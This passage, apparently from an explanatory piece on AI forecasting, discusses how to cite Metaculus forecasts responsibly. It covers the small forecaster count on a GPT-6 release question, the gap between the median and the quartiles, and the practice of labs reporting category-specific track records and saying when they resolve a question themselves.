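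The GPT-5 question had 393 forecasters, while a related question about GPT-6's release had 16. Both pages show a single prominent figure in the same format, so a reader who sees only the figure can't tell how few people made the GPT-6 forecast.

Citing only the median of a forecast can make an event look more surprising than the full distribution does. The 16 forecasters' median date for the release of GPT-6 was 9 March 2027, and OpenAI had released it by the autumn of 2026, about half a year earlier. But their lower quartile was 26 September 2026, so they had given a release by then a chance of about one in four, and an event with that chance is not very surprising. Forecasts for yes-or-no questions are easier to cite correctly because the probability is the whole distribution.

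Metaculus found that its forecasts on AI questions beat simple baselines, and did better on questions about numbers and dates than on yes-or-no questions. But that record covers all kinds of AI questions, and the tournament's errors differed by category. A lab that cites a benchmark forecast should therefore give the forecasters' record on benchmark questions. If the question is about the lab's own announcement, as with the dangerous-capability thresholds, the lab should also say that it settled the question itself.
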